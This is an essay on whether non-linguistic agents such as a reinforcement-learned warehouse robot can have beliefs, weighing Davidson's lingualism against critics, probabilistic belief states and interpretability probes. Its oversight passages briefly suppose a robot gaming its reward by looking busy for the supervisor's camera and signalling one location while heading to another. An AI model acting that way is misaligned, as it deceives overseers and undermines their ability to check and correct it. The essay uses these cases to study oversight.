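# Belief Without Language: Robots, Learned Policies and Oversight

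## Belief, policies and world models: the terms of the question

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a creature without language can believe anything. To believe something, as the term is used here, is to take it to be the case. Donald Davidson, the most influential sceptic, argued in the 1980s that only creatures with language can have beliefs, a view called lingualism. The dispute began with infants and dogs but now extends to robots and other artificial agents, some of which keep track of objects they cannot see and choose actions by predicting the results, without using words. Whether such agents have beliefs depends partly on what belief is and partly on what goes on inside them.

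A warehouse robot fetches packages. Its controller is a neural network that learned the job from a numerical reward for each delivery, and it neither produces nor understands language. The robot's camera follows a package along a conveyor until the package passes behind one of two screens, A on the left and B on the right. The robot spends the next minute on other work, unable to see the package. It then drives around screen A and picks the package up. When it set off, did it believe that the package was behind A?

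An overseer, who has to check and correct the robot's conduct, has a practical reason to ask whether it has beliefs. Suppose the robot drives to A while the package sits behind B. It may have lost track of the package and need a better sensor or a longer memory. Or perhaps something in the network did register the package at B, but the robot went to A because a badly designed reward favored looking busy in front of the supervisor's camera. In that case, a better sensor wouldn't help. The two failures look the same to someone watching the robot. We would ordinarily tell them apart by asking what the robot believed, so the overseer needs to know whether that question has an answer.

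### Belief, propositional attitudes and representation

In English-language philosophy of mind, the standard definition of belief is taking something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). This covers much that nobody would call a conviction, such as people's beliefs that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. They continue to believe these things while thinking about something else. The definition does not mention consciousness, although some accounts of belief include it.

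Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A person can believe, hope or fear that the package is behind A, and these are different attitudes to a single proposition. Unlike a desire, a belief is mistaken if its proposition is false. Someone who merely wants the package to be behind A has made no mistake if it is behind B. The two sentences about snow also show that a proposition belongs to no particular language. Davidson denied that an agent with no language at all can have attitudes to propositions, and the example leaves open whether he was right.

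A representation is a state inside an agent that stands for something, usually something outside it. On Fred Dretske's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, an organism represents that something is so when it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if that thing is so, and the subsystem is in that state. The account allows for error because a subsystem can fail to perform its function. Certain marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down and away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. Dretske's account treats the magnets as a representational system but does not credit the bacteria with full-fledged beliefs, which he thought required an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. The warehouse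 robot does learn, but an engineer who found a representation of the package's location inside it would need more evidence before she could call that representation a belief.

### How training shapes a policy

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes how this works in general as a loop. The policy picks an action based on the agent's internal state. The environment then returns a new observation, and an update function computes the next internal state from the old one, the action and the observation. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In the robot's case, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable weights. As the network acts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely.

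The warehouse robot receives reward only for deliveries. Nobody tells the network that packages continue to exist behind screens or sets aside part of it to record where they are. If the trained network carries that information, it is because the information helped increase reward during training. The designers therefore cannot determine what the robot tracks from their plans for it.

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes behaviour cloning, in which engineers record people or other controllers doing a task and adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the recorded actions. The training objective is agreement with the demonstrator, so the method has no explicit way to improve on her. The network may also learn less than the recordings suggest. A demonstrator who remembers where the package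 went will drive to A, but a network that receives only the current camera image may lack the information needed to copy her choice.

### Reactive policies, memory and explicit world models

A purely reactive policy responds only to the latest observation. If the two screens look the same whichever one hides the package, a reactive robot must treat both cases alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building, which would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. They add that some randomness helps because it stops the robot from looping forever. A warehouse robot that chose a screen at random would find the package on its first try half the time. It could do better without any inner memory if it turned to face screen A as the package disappeared behind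 it and stayed pointing that way. Success at fetching hidden objects is therefore weak evidence of an inner record unless the test rules out such tricks.

A policy with memory keeps information from earlier observations, either in an internal state or as a stored sequence of past images. Recent robotics experiments show that success can depend on this information. *ActiveArena* (2026) compares two controllers on a task in which the robot must inspect the colour on the back of an object, turn the object round again and place it on the matching target. MemER, which has a memory, retains the colour and completes the placement. π0.5, used as a typical memoryless policy, loses the result of its inspection and inspects the object again. In the real-robot trials of *MemoryVAM* (2026), a memoryless policy's performance collapsed when the scene did not show how much of the task was done, while a version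 with memory averaged 78.0% success across five settings. One benchmark task in *Memory Without Curation* (2026) resembles the warehouse case. A screen hides a target object on a shelf, and the robot must then pick out the corresponding object on a table.

An agent that remembers where a package went may still be unable to predict what will happen to it. An agent has a world model if it contains enough information to predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. Zhu notes that researchers also use the term more loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. A world model is explicit when designers have built and trained a separate component to make the predictions. The agent can then use this component to compare the likely outcomes of several sequences of actions before it acts. It usually carries out only the first step of the best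 sequence, then plans again after a new observation.

*SCOUT* (2026) describes a system of this sort for cluttered scenes. The system reconstructs the part of the scene that the robot cannot see, then uses a world model to evaluate how different actions would reveal hidden structure. The paper uses the term "hidden-scene belief". The system also consults a language model for suggestions about where to search, so it is not free of language. A policy trained without a reconstruction component or world model may still contain the same sort of information about the hidden scene, spread through its weights and activations, and researchers have begun to look for it there.

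Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network that has already learned from images and text on the web and training it further, usually on demonstrations, to control a robot. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) formally defines the policy as one that receives a written instruction, along with a history of camera images and readings of the robot's posture, and returns a short sequence of actions. According to Kadam's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than one billion and runs on consumer graphics hardware.

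These models are awkward test cases for lingualism because, if one of them fetched the package, a follower of Davidson could attribute this to its training on text. The warehouse robot is a cleaner example because it has no such training.

Exposure to text has not solved the problem of hidden objects either. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) briefly showed a simulated robot arm a ball under one of two suspended mugs. The mugs then dropped, hiding the ball, and the robot had to lift the mug covering it. Five current policies, four of them vision-language-action models, succeeded in 0 to 0.3% of trials. Guru and colleagues blame the policies' inability to handle a history of observations. Poor memory cannot be the whole explanation, since a policy that reliably lifted one mug at random would have succeeded in about 50% of trials.

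### What engineers call a belief state

Engineers have a technical use of "belief" of their own. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an environment, given everything the agent has observed and done. In the scheme of Kaelbling and colleagues, one component, the state estimator, keeps the distribution up to date, and the policy chooses actions on the basis of the distribution, because it has no access to the true state. The new probability of a state is proportional to the likelihood of the latest observation in that state, multiplied by the summed probability of having moved into that state from each of the earlier ones:

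$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Here *b* is the old distribution and *b′* is the new one. *T* gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, and *O* gives the probability of observation *o* after arriving in *s′*. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The warehouse has two hidden states, since the package is behind either screen A or screen B. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each and has a sensor that identifies the correct screen 80% of the time. The sensor reads "screen A". The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability of A rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

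Now suppose that time passes, and that with probability 0.1 the package has switched screens. It is behind A if it was there and stayed, or if it was behind B and moved, so the probability of A is now 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. The probability has fallen from 0.80 even though the robot has observed nothing new. Then the sensor reads "screen B". The weights are 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 for A and 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208 for B, and the probability of A falls to 0.148 / 0.356, or about 0.42. If the package had been unable to move, the two conflicting readings would have cancelled out and left the odds even, but because it may have moved between them, the later reading counts for more.

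As long as the agent computes the distribution correctly, no further detail about past observations or actions would improve its estimate of the present state, so it can discard the history. The agent can also use the distribution to judge when to look before acting. At 0.42 against 0.58, a robot might do well to drive first to a spot from which it can see behind both screens.

None of this settles whether the robot has a belief in the philosopher's sense. Kaelbling and colleagues used the word for a probability distribution over states. They considered using the single most probable state instead, but chose the distribution because an agent that is lost should sometimes stop and ask for directions. The robot also doesn't have to compute the number for it to exist. Anyone with the sensor log and the two error rates can work out 0.42 on paper, even for a reactive robot with no memory. If a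 robot does contain a state estimator, the number's accuracy depends on the error rates supplied to it, and practical systems often compute only an approximation.

Another difficulty is that, even in an agent that plainly has beliefs, a high probability does not always amount to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman with a lottery ticket. She may assign a probability of 0.9999 to losing and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright that her son is at school, of which she is less certain. If so, no probability threshold marks where belief begins, and the formula gives no reason to say that the robot believed the package was behind A at 0.80 and had stopped believing it at 0.42. But the engineers' use of the word "belief" does not count against the robot. A state estimator that guides action may be just what some theories of belief require,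 though showing this requires an argument about belief.

### Probes, interventions and honest reports

Researchers use probes to find out what a trained network keeps track of. A probe is a simple function trained to predict a chosen fact, such as which screen hides the package, from the network's internal activations. If it predicts the fact correctly on new trials, the activations contain that information, though the policy may not use it.

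An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information a probe detects. The researcher changes the agent's internal state or its input and watches what else changes. If she alters the activations so that the probe's reading flips from A to B, and the robot then drives to B, the altered state was helping to steer it.

Overseers also want reports they can rely on. A report is honest if it matches what the agent believes, and truthful if it matches the facts. Suppose the robot has a lamp for each screen, and its policy lights one to show where the package is. Someone then moves the package to B out of the robot's sight. If the robot believes the package is at A and lights lamp A, its report is honest but false. If it lights lamp B only because that lamp has earned more reward in the past, and then heads for A, its report is true but dishonest. The overseer can check whether the report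 is true by looking behind the screens, but to check whether it is honest she must know what the robot believes, and therefore whether it believes anything.

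## Davidson's case that only speakers have beliefs

In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm used a story to argue that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

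The dog's mistake helps Malcolm's case. Its behaviour fits where the cat seemed to be heading rather than where it went, and people ordinarily explain such a mismatch by citing a false belief. The warehouse robot that drives to screen A while the package sits behind B gives an overseer the same kind of evidence.

Davidson answered Malcolm in *Rational Animals* (1982), building on his earlier paper *Thought and Talk* (1975). Couto (2022) recounts in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?* that the earlier paper claimed a creature can have thoughts, meaning propositional attitudes in general, only if it interprets someone else's speech. The creature must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, to understand what others say and think. Davidson did not claim that thinking is silent talking, or that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He assumed that an observer who sees enough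 of an agent's behaviour can tell what the agent believes, so he was not sceptical about other minds. He denied that the dog had beliefs because he thought that a single belief requires a very complex pattern of behaviour and that only creatures with language display one.

### Which belief does the dog have?

One of his arguments turns on how finely we tell beliefs apart.

1. A belief presents its object in one way rather than another, so two descriptions of the same object can give two different beliefs.
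2. If a creature does not speak, its behaviour cannot settle which description captures what it believes.
3. We therefore have no good grounds for saying that it has one of these beliefs rather than another.

The oak in Malcolm's story happens to be the oldest tree in sight. A person who doesn't know how old the trees are might believe that the cat went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Replacing one phrase with the other would turn a true report of her belief into a false one. Philosophers call this feature opacity, and Davidson treated it as a mark of propositional attitudes. He found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. Couto gives the example of Fido, who wags his tail when his owner gets home. If the owner is also the President of the United States,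 we could equally say that Fido believes his owner is home or that he believes the President is home, and his tail-wagging gives us no way to choose.

Someone who thinks the dog has beliefs might say only that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it. This leaves open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replied that even this report implies that the dog thinks of the tree in some way, and he doubted that any description of the tree would capture that way of thinking.

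Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), finds a gap in the reasoning. Both propositional attitudes and language make fine distinctions, but this shows that attitudes need language only if nothing else can make such distinctions. She mentions Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking takes place in an inner code, a "language of thought", which a creature could have without being able to speak or understand speech. She also asks whether all human beliefs are as definite as the argument assumes.

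Experiments could distinguish, without words, between some descriptions of what a robot has registered. Suppose the warehouse screens have different colours, and someone swaps them, along with whatever is behind them, while the robot is busy elsewhere. The robot will drive to the red screen's new position if it had registered the package as behind the red screen, but will drive left if it had registered the package as on the left. No such experiment would distinguish "the package" from "the thing that brings reward" if the two always went together, so some of Davidson's worry remains.

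The strength of the argument from description depends on how definite a belief has to be. As Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson regarded beliefs as what an interpreter attributes to a person to make sense of what she says and does. Where several sets of attributions do this equally well, there is no further fact about which set is correct. Davidson also suggested that the propositions we use to report beliefs may be "overdesigned" for that purpose. If people can have beliefs despite some indeterminacy, perhaps a dog can have beliefs that are more indeterminate. A follower of Davidson has to say that the indeterminacy in the dog's case is so great that the dog has no beliefs, and the argument from description does not establish that.

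### One belief needs many

A further argument starts from what anyone must believe in order to have a belief about a tree.

1. A belief has its content only through its place among many other beliefs, most of them true and consistent with one another.
2. We have no idea how to tell whether a speechless creature has enough of the others.
3. Our confidence in the original attribution is therefore misplaced.

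Davidson thought the dog could not believe of something that it is a tree unless it also believed a good deal about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He had no fixed list in mind, but if a creature believed none of these things, there would be no reason to say its belief was about a tree. Some of the supporting beliefs concern particular matters, such as whether the cat seen running a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood. Others are logical, since a thought that had none of the usual implications would be a different thought. Hoping or fearing that the cat went up the oak needs the same support. Davidson concluded that the attitudes "come only as a matched set", although he allowed for borderline cases.

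The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock thought such considerations supported a weaker conclusion. According to Couto, the literature contains two alternatives to lingualism. Mentalists hold that thought does not depend on language, so an animal's thoughts may differ from an adult human's only in degree. The intermediate position is that animals can have thoughts and concepts, but of a different kind from ours. Glock called Davidson the most important contemporary lingualist, but argued that Davidson's reflections point towards "a modified intermediate position".

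On the intermediate position, Malcolm's dog has no concept of a tree as a living thing that needs water, but it may still sort the tall objects around it into those that cats escape up and those they don't. It may also expect these objects to stay where they are, and expect a cat that has gone up one to remain there for a while. These expectations support one another a little, and they could give the dog a belief that we report, inaccurately, by saying that it thinks the cat is up the oak.

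A Davidsonian would answer that this gives up the attribution it set out to defend. If "tree" is the wrong word, we still have to say what the dog does believe, and "thing that cats escape up" raises the same questions about what else the dog must believe. We also have to explain why the small network contains beliefs at all, when it might be a set of dispositions to run, stop and bark. Davidson's main argument addresses that problem, but the appeal to a network does not. He acknowledged this, writing that the appeal and the point about descriptions together suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language", which Glock could accept.

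### Dogs, missiles and useful explanations

We explain and predict what dogs do by saying what they believe and want, and we have no general alternative that works as well. Davidson accepted that this justifies the practice, but he denied that it shows dogs have beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may have no better way to explain a missile's movements than to suppose that it wants to destroy an airplane and believes that turning left will help. She would be justified in saying so, but wrong. The better explanation is that people who had those desires and beliefs built the missile to move that way. Davidson thought this explanation was better because it does not credit the missile with the potential for the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

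Davidson saw that dogs differ from missiles. Many animals behave much more like humans, and often we have no better way to explain their behavior than by attributing beliefs to them. So he needed to identify something that thought requires and that dogs lack because they have no language.

The comparison with the missile only partly fits a trained robot. The warehouse company wanted deliveries, so one could trace the robot's apparent desire back to its makers. But nobody at the company had a belief about which screen the package was behind, and training, not a programmer, produced whatever guides the search. We therefore can't attribute the apparent belief that the package is behind A to a person instead. Davidson's remaining reason for dismissing the missile, that its behaviour is narrow, does count against a machine that only fetches packages.

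### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument runs as follows, in the form that Roskies gives it.

1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. So if it has propositional attitudes, it has language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few would dispute that wanting or fearing something requires some beliefs, so the argument depends on the other two premises. Malcolm also thought that language marks a boundary, but he held that a dog can believe the cat went up the oak without language, and needs language only to be aware that it believes this. Davidson thought that a creature that can't be aware of its beliefs can't have any.

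His reason has to do with surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket. I empty the pocket, find no coin, and am surprised. To be surprised, I must do more than replace my old belief with a new one. I must be aware of a contrast between what I believed before and what I believe now, and so come to believe that my earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which I could not have without the concept of belief. A creature with no beliefs could be startled but not surprised. Davidson added that nobody could have the general stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind. He meant that a believer must be able to find out that it was wrong and recognise the error as an error, not that we think about our beliefs whenever we have them.

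The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is the one from being open to correction to being aware of correction. When a sensor reading goes against the estimate held by the engineers' state estimator, a new number replaces the old one. The estimator does not record that the old estimate was poor, or keep it for comparison. If a creature could hold beliefs and revise them in this way, it would have beliefs without the concept of belief. Davidson would say that such a creature merely changes state. He held that a creature may discriminate colours and shapes, learn to find more food and respond to new things as it did to old ones without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is so. The coin example shows what grasping this difference involves, but it does not show that every believer must grasp it.

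The American philosopher Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that has no language but does grasp the concept of belief. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth, where humans watch him through one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it has not softened. He tries again, more methodically, and fails. He paces, then sits and stares ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, piles much more wood on the fire, heats the metal again and manages to work it. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

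Davidson complained that Weiss's wording assumed what Weiss needed to show, but agreed that the case depends on whether Arthur is surprised. If he is, he has beliefs, including beliefs about his beliefs. On Davidson's own theory, Arthur cannot be surprised because he has never communicated with anyone. Davidson did not otherwise explain what Arthur was doing for those fifteen minutes. The missile's behavior could be explained by its makers' intentions instead of beliefs, but there is no such alternative explanation for Arthur's. A reader who finds the description of Arthur coherent has some reason to doubt that the concept of belief requires language.

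### Triangulation

According to Davidson, to have the concept of belief is to have the idea of objective truth, the idea that how things are does not depend on what one believes about them. Speakers have this idea because they need it to understand disagreement. If someone disagrees with me about where the cat is, I can understand them only if I take us to be talking about the same cat in the same world, where at most one of us is right. But Davidson also needed to show that a creature could acquire the idea only through language. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, and he offered an analogy instead of an argument.

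Davidson proposed that the idea of objective truth depends on something like triangulation between two creatures. In ordinary triangulation, a person sights an object from two places, and the object lies where the two lines cross. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction many objects lay, but not how far away they were. In Davidson's version, the second sighting comes from another creature. Each creature responds to the object and to the other's responses, and language forms the base line between them.

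The course notes *Donald Davidson*, by a philosophy lecturer named Murphy, give an example that Davidson did not use. Two monkeys both scream when they see a lion, and each learns to climb a tree when the other screams. One day, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as it would to a gazelle. The other sees the lion and a response that does not fit it. A monkey living alone might make the same mistake and suffer for it, but its response could not count as incorrect, because there would be no other monkey's response to compare it with.

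Davidson also uses triangulation to settle what a thought is about. When a dog barks at a cat, the causes of the bark include the cat, the light reflected from the cat and the stimulation of the dog's eyes. In an essay that Couto quotes at length, Davidson says the bark is a response to the cat rather than to the light because a second creature shares that cause, and the shared cause fixes the content. When a child is learning to talk, the shared cause is the object that both child and teacher are responding to.

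Roskies objects that nothing in this picture requires speech, since two animals that hunt together or warn each other also respond to a common object and to each other. She also objects that the other creature cannot give me the idea of an external world unless I already take that creature to be part of one.

A Davidsonian can answer the objection about speech by distinguishing a creature whose behaviour gets corrected from one that understands the correction. Young vervet monkeys, for example, often give the wrong alarm call, then improve after older ones respond in ways that look like correction. In a later essay, which Couto quotes, Davidson compared toilet-training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. The behaviour changes, but neither the dog nor the bathtub masters a concept. Couto concludes that nobody could tell from watching the monkeys whether the older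 ones are spotting errors or simply adapting.

As for the circularity, Davidson maintained, in an essay on the concept of the self, that knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the world arise together, with none prior to the others. If so, a creature does not have to recognise another as external before triangulation can begin. This removes the circle, but it leaves unexplained how any creature gets from responding to another to having all of this knowledge. Davidson thought human infants do it by learning words from adults, but he had no argument that this is the only way.

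### Three readings of "concept of belief"

Roskies argues more generally that "the concept of belief" can have several meanings, none of which makes both of Davidson's controversial premises true.

On what Roskies calls the robust reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute false beliefs to others. Psychologists test this by asking a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. According to many researchers, children pass the test at around four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs. So belief does not require the robust concept. Some psychologists credit much younger infants with an understanding of false belief, based on tests that use no words. If they are right, the robust concept does not require language. The argument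 fails whether or not they are right, though Roskies notes that later work might overturn the infant findings.

On the much less demanding deflationary reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it understands that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson had in mind, given what he says about surprise and objective truth. She is willing to suppose that all believers need this understanding, but she denies that it requires language. Infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, and she counts this as surprise.

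An intermediate reading requires a creature to be able to attribute mental states to itself or others, but not to pass the false-belief test. If any mental state with content counts, some animals seem to meet this requirement. In one set of experiments, low-ranking primates approached food in the presence of a dominant male only when he could not see the food. The requirement might instead be to attribute beliefs in particular. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals do this, and that the ability may depend on language, but she sees no reason to think that every believer has it. A creature would surely have to believe things before it could have beliefs about its beliefs.

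| What the concept of belief requires | Must every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing false beliefs to others | No, judging by two- and three-year-olds | Disputed; no, if the infant studies hold up |
| Understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No, if longer looking shows surprise |
| Attributing some mental state with content | Doubtful | No, judging by primates competing for food |
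| Attributing beliefs as such, short of passing the false-belief test | No clear argument that it must | Possibly |

Roskies suggests that the argument looks persuasive because readers switch between two concepts of belief. They think of the deflationary concept when they agree that every believer must have the concept of belief, and of a more demanding one when they agree that the concept requires language. Both premises then seem true, but the conclusion does not follow because they concern different concepts.

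The robust reading poses the least trouble for Davidson's defenders, since Roskies agrees that nothing in his texts commits him to it. On the deflationary reading, they can dispute what the looking experiments measure. An infant that looks longer has registered a mismatch, but Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and a mismatch can startle an infant without surprising it. Roskies writes that a speechless child need only compare an image of the hidden objects with the scene in front of him and let his senses overrule the image, and that we might then credit him with a concept of reality. An engineer could build a device that does exactly this by storing a predicted camera image, subtracting the actual one and correcting its estimate by the difference. If that is enough for a concept of reality, many simple machines have one. Davidson would conclude that the standard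 is too low. Roskies could accept that these machines have a concept of reality, or she would have to specify a further requirement that infants meet and the device does not.

On the intermediate reading, the Davidsonian can deny that belief comes before belief about belief. If thoughts about oneself, about others and about the world arise together, a creature never has beliefs without also having beliefs about beliefs. Couto adds that Davidson's later papers rely on the concept of belief directly and seem to drop the appeal to surprise, which protects the argument from the experiments on infants. But surprise was the only sign of belief Davidson had offered that a creature without language might show. Without it, he needs an independent reason to think that only speakers can have the concept of belief, and he had admitted he could not supply one.

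Ellis traces the difficulty to Davidson's starting point. Davidson thought about belief by imagining a "radical interpreter", who must work out what a stranger's words mean with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the stranger believes. She assumes at first that the stranger agrees with her about most things. If he says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, she takes him to be talking about rabbits. Eventually he says something that would be absurd if he agreed with her, and she then has a use for the idea that he believes something false. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson wrote that the concept of belief takes up the slack between what people hold true and what is true.

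This may well describe how one speaker makes sense of another. Ellis asks why it should tell us what belief is, and finds no defence in Davidson's work of starting from the interpretation of speech that doesn't already assume that starting point. He does not conclude that the starting point is mistaken, but Davidson gives no reason to adopt it to someone who thinks beliefs are states inside an agent that exist whether or not anybody could interpret it. Even someone who starts from interpretation may ask, as Roskies does, why only speech should count, since people and animals do many things without words that we can interpret perfectly well.

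### Denial or doubt?

Couto proposes a milder reading, on which Davidson never denied that speechless creatures think and his arguments show only that we could never confirm that they do. On this reading, we can still say that Fido believes his owner is home, because it explains the wagging tail, but the explanation's success is no evidence that Fido literally has the belief. To support her reading, she quotes a remark from *Thought and Talk* in which Davidson calls what he has just outlined "not an argument, but a proposal".

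The milder position is easier to defend, and it may be the most that the arguments support, but it is hard to find in *Rational Animals*. Davidson's thesis there is that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. He looks for a condition that would let us keep using belief to explain what speechless creatures do while recognising that they "do not actually have propositional attitudes". He closes by saying that only communicators have rationality, by which he means propositional attitudes. He was tentative about whether he had proved the thesis, and Couto reads that doubt into the thesis itself.

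The two readings differ in practice for someone overseeing a robot. If a machine without language cannot believe anything, it cannot be dishonest either, because it has no beliefs to misrepresent. If we merely cannot confirm that it has beliefs, it may be dishonest, and we could not find out by watching it.

### What an artefact would need

Davidson discussed machines in two essays of 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*, both in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). They are more open-minded than his essay on animals might suggest. A person is a physical object that obeys physical laws, so he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an object that thinks.

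*Turing's Test* examines Alan Turing's proposal that we judge a computer by whether an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, can tell which is which. Davidson had no objection to judging a machine from the outside, but he thought the interrogator observes too little. She can find out that the machine's sentences are grammatical and that its answers suit her questions, but not how its words connect with things in the world. A programmer who understood English might have made those connections himself and given the machine only links between words, in which case the programmer meant something by the words and the machine did not. Davidson therefore wanted an interpreter to watch the machine respond to objects that she can perceive too.

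Even that is not enough if the interpreter knows nothing of the machine's past. Someone might say "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears, but have learned the word only from creatures that look just like dogs, which Davidson calls "cogs". His word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken when he uses it for a dog. What an agent means depends partly on what it has dealt with in the past. Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of history each kind of thought requires.

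In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson asks what we could take away from a person without taking away thought, and what we would have to add to a computer to make it think. He doesn't think origin is essential. In the companion essay, he says that if his best friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, he would probably not change his mind about whether the friend could think. Nor does he think the material is essential, and he is happy to consider a thinker made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice. Size and shape might matter, because they could prevent an object from communicating its beliefs, feelings and intentions to us.

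Davidson argues that nothing can think without a history of causal dealings with the world. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson concludes that it has no thoughts, because it has no history of dealings with those friends or anything else, and not because it was created by accident. Likewise, an artefact can think only if it can learn and has already learned from its causal dealings with the world.

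Davidson thought the main thing to add to a computer was "an enormous supporting repertoire". He took talk of computers playing chess to be metaphorical. A chess player must understand what winning is in general, not just at chess, and so needs some idea of rules and of activities pursued for their own sake. She must also move her pieces for reasons, which requires desires. Ordinary desires compete with other desires, change with experience and grow stale after repeated frustration, so an agent with a single fixed aim does not really want anything.

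Davidson also thought that having one belief requires having many others. A computer might tell us that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it does not know this unless it knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson thought that adding enough facts like these would in principle make a difference. Until then, information and even goals may be "represented in the system", but we cannot interpret the system as having them.

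Davidson then argues that complete knowledge of a machine's program would not tell us what the machine thinks, because a program specifies how the machine turns some marks into others but not what the marks stand for. We identify beliefs by what they are about and by their logical relations to one another. If a woman believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we should hesitate to interpret a remark of hers as expressing the opposite belief, since a state without the usual logical relations would not be that belief. Anyone who attributes thoughts must therefore find the thinker largely rational by the attributor's own standards. Physicists face no such constraint when they study quarks. Davidson concludes that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs, whatever its design, material or program, is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's.

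### The warehouse robot

The robot meets Davidson's requirement about causal history better than his other requirements. If it learned its job on the warehouse floor, whatever tracks packages in its network was shaped by real packages that passed in front of its own camera. It has therefore learned, as Davidson requires. If its engineers froze the network's weights when training ended, it is less certain that the robot can still learn, because it retains information about a particular package for a few minutes but acquires no new abilities.

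Common engineering practices produce harder cases. Engineers often train robots in simulation, and a robot trained that way has encountered no real packages before it starts work. By the reasoning about dogs and cogs, its internal states might concern simulated packages, and it would be making a mistake each time it applied them to real ones. Now suppose the company copies one robot's trained network into fifty new machines. The new robots have never encountered a package, but their states trace back to packages through the first robot. This gives them a better claim to states about packages than the creature from the swamp had to thoughts about the world, since its resemblance to Davidson was pure coincidence. But Davidson also said that a computer may not know anything about dogs even if knowledge of dogs played a part in its history, and he gave no rule for deciding when such a history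 is enough.

A system trained only on text meets this condition less clearly than the robot does. It is connected to packages through people who had handled them and wrote some of the sentences it learned from, but it has never responded to a package alongside someone else who could see it. In this respect it resembles the machine whose programmer supplied the connection between words and things. The system does better than the robot on the supporting repertoire, since it can at least produce answers about Turin and Tuesdays, which play no part in what the robot does.

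Fetching packages is a single skill, and Davidson's remarks about chess apply to it almost unchanged. To want to deliver a package, the robot would need other wants that could compete with this one, but its training rewarded only deliveries. A robot that sometimes breaks off a delivery to recharge its battery gives an interpreter slightly more evidence, though still far less than Davidson required. Engineers could add tasks, but they could not easily say when they had added enough, because Davidson gave no threshold, and in *Turing's Test* he allowed that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

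The demand for rationality is harder to apply. When the robot finds nothing behind A and drives straight to B, an observer can describe it as reasoning that the package was behind one screen or the other. This makes sense of the behaviour, as it would with a person. But a short rule, "if one screen fails, try the other", would produce the same movements, and the robot does too little else for the observer to tell whether it is acting from a reason or a habit. Similarly, if a mostly consistent person signalled B but went to A, that would suggest a lie. When the robot lights the lamp for B but drives to A, there is so little other behaviour to interpret that the mismatch may only suggest that the lamp and the wheels respond to different things.

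An engineer could also look inside the robot's network. Davidson's warning about programs applies to someone who knows only how the network transforms numbers. A researcher can learn more by training a probe on recordings of where the package was, which connects the network's internal states with something outside it. Davidson could allow that such a probe finds a representation of the package. He would still require the surrounding beliefs and desires before calling it a belief, and he would look for them in the robot's behavior.

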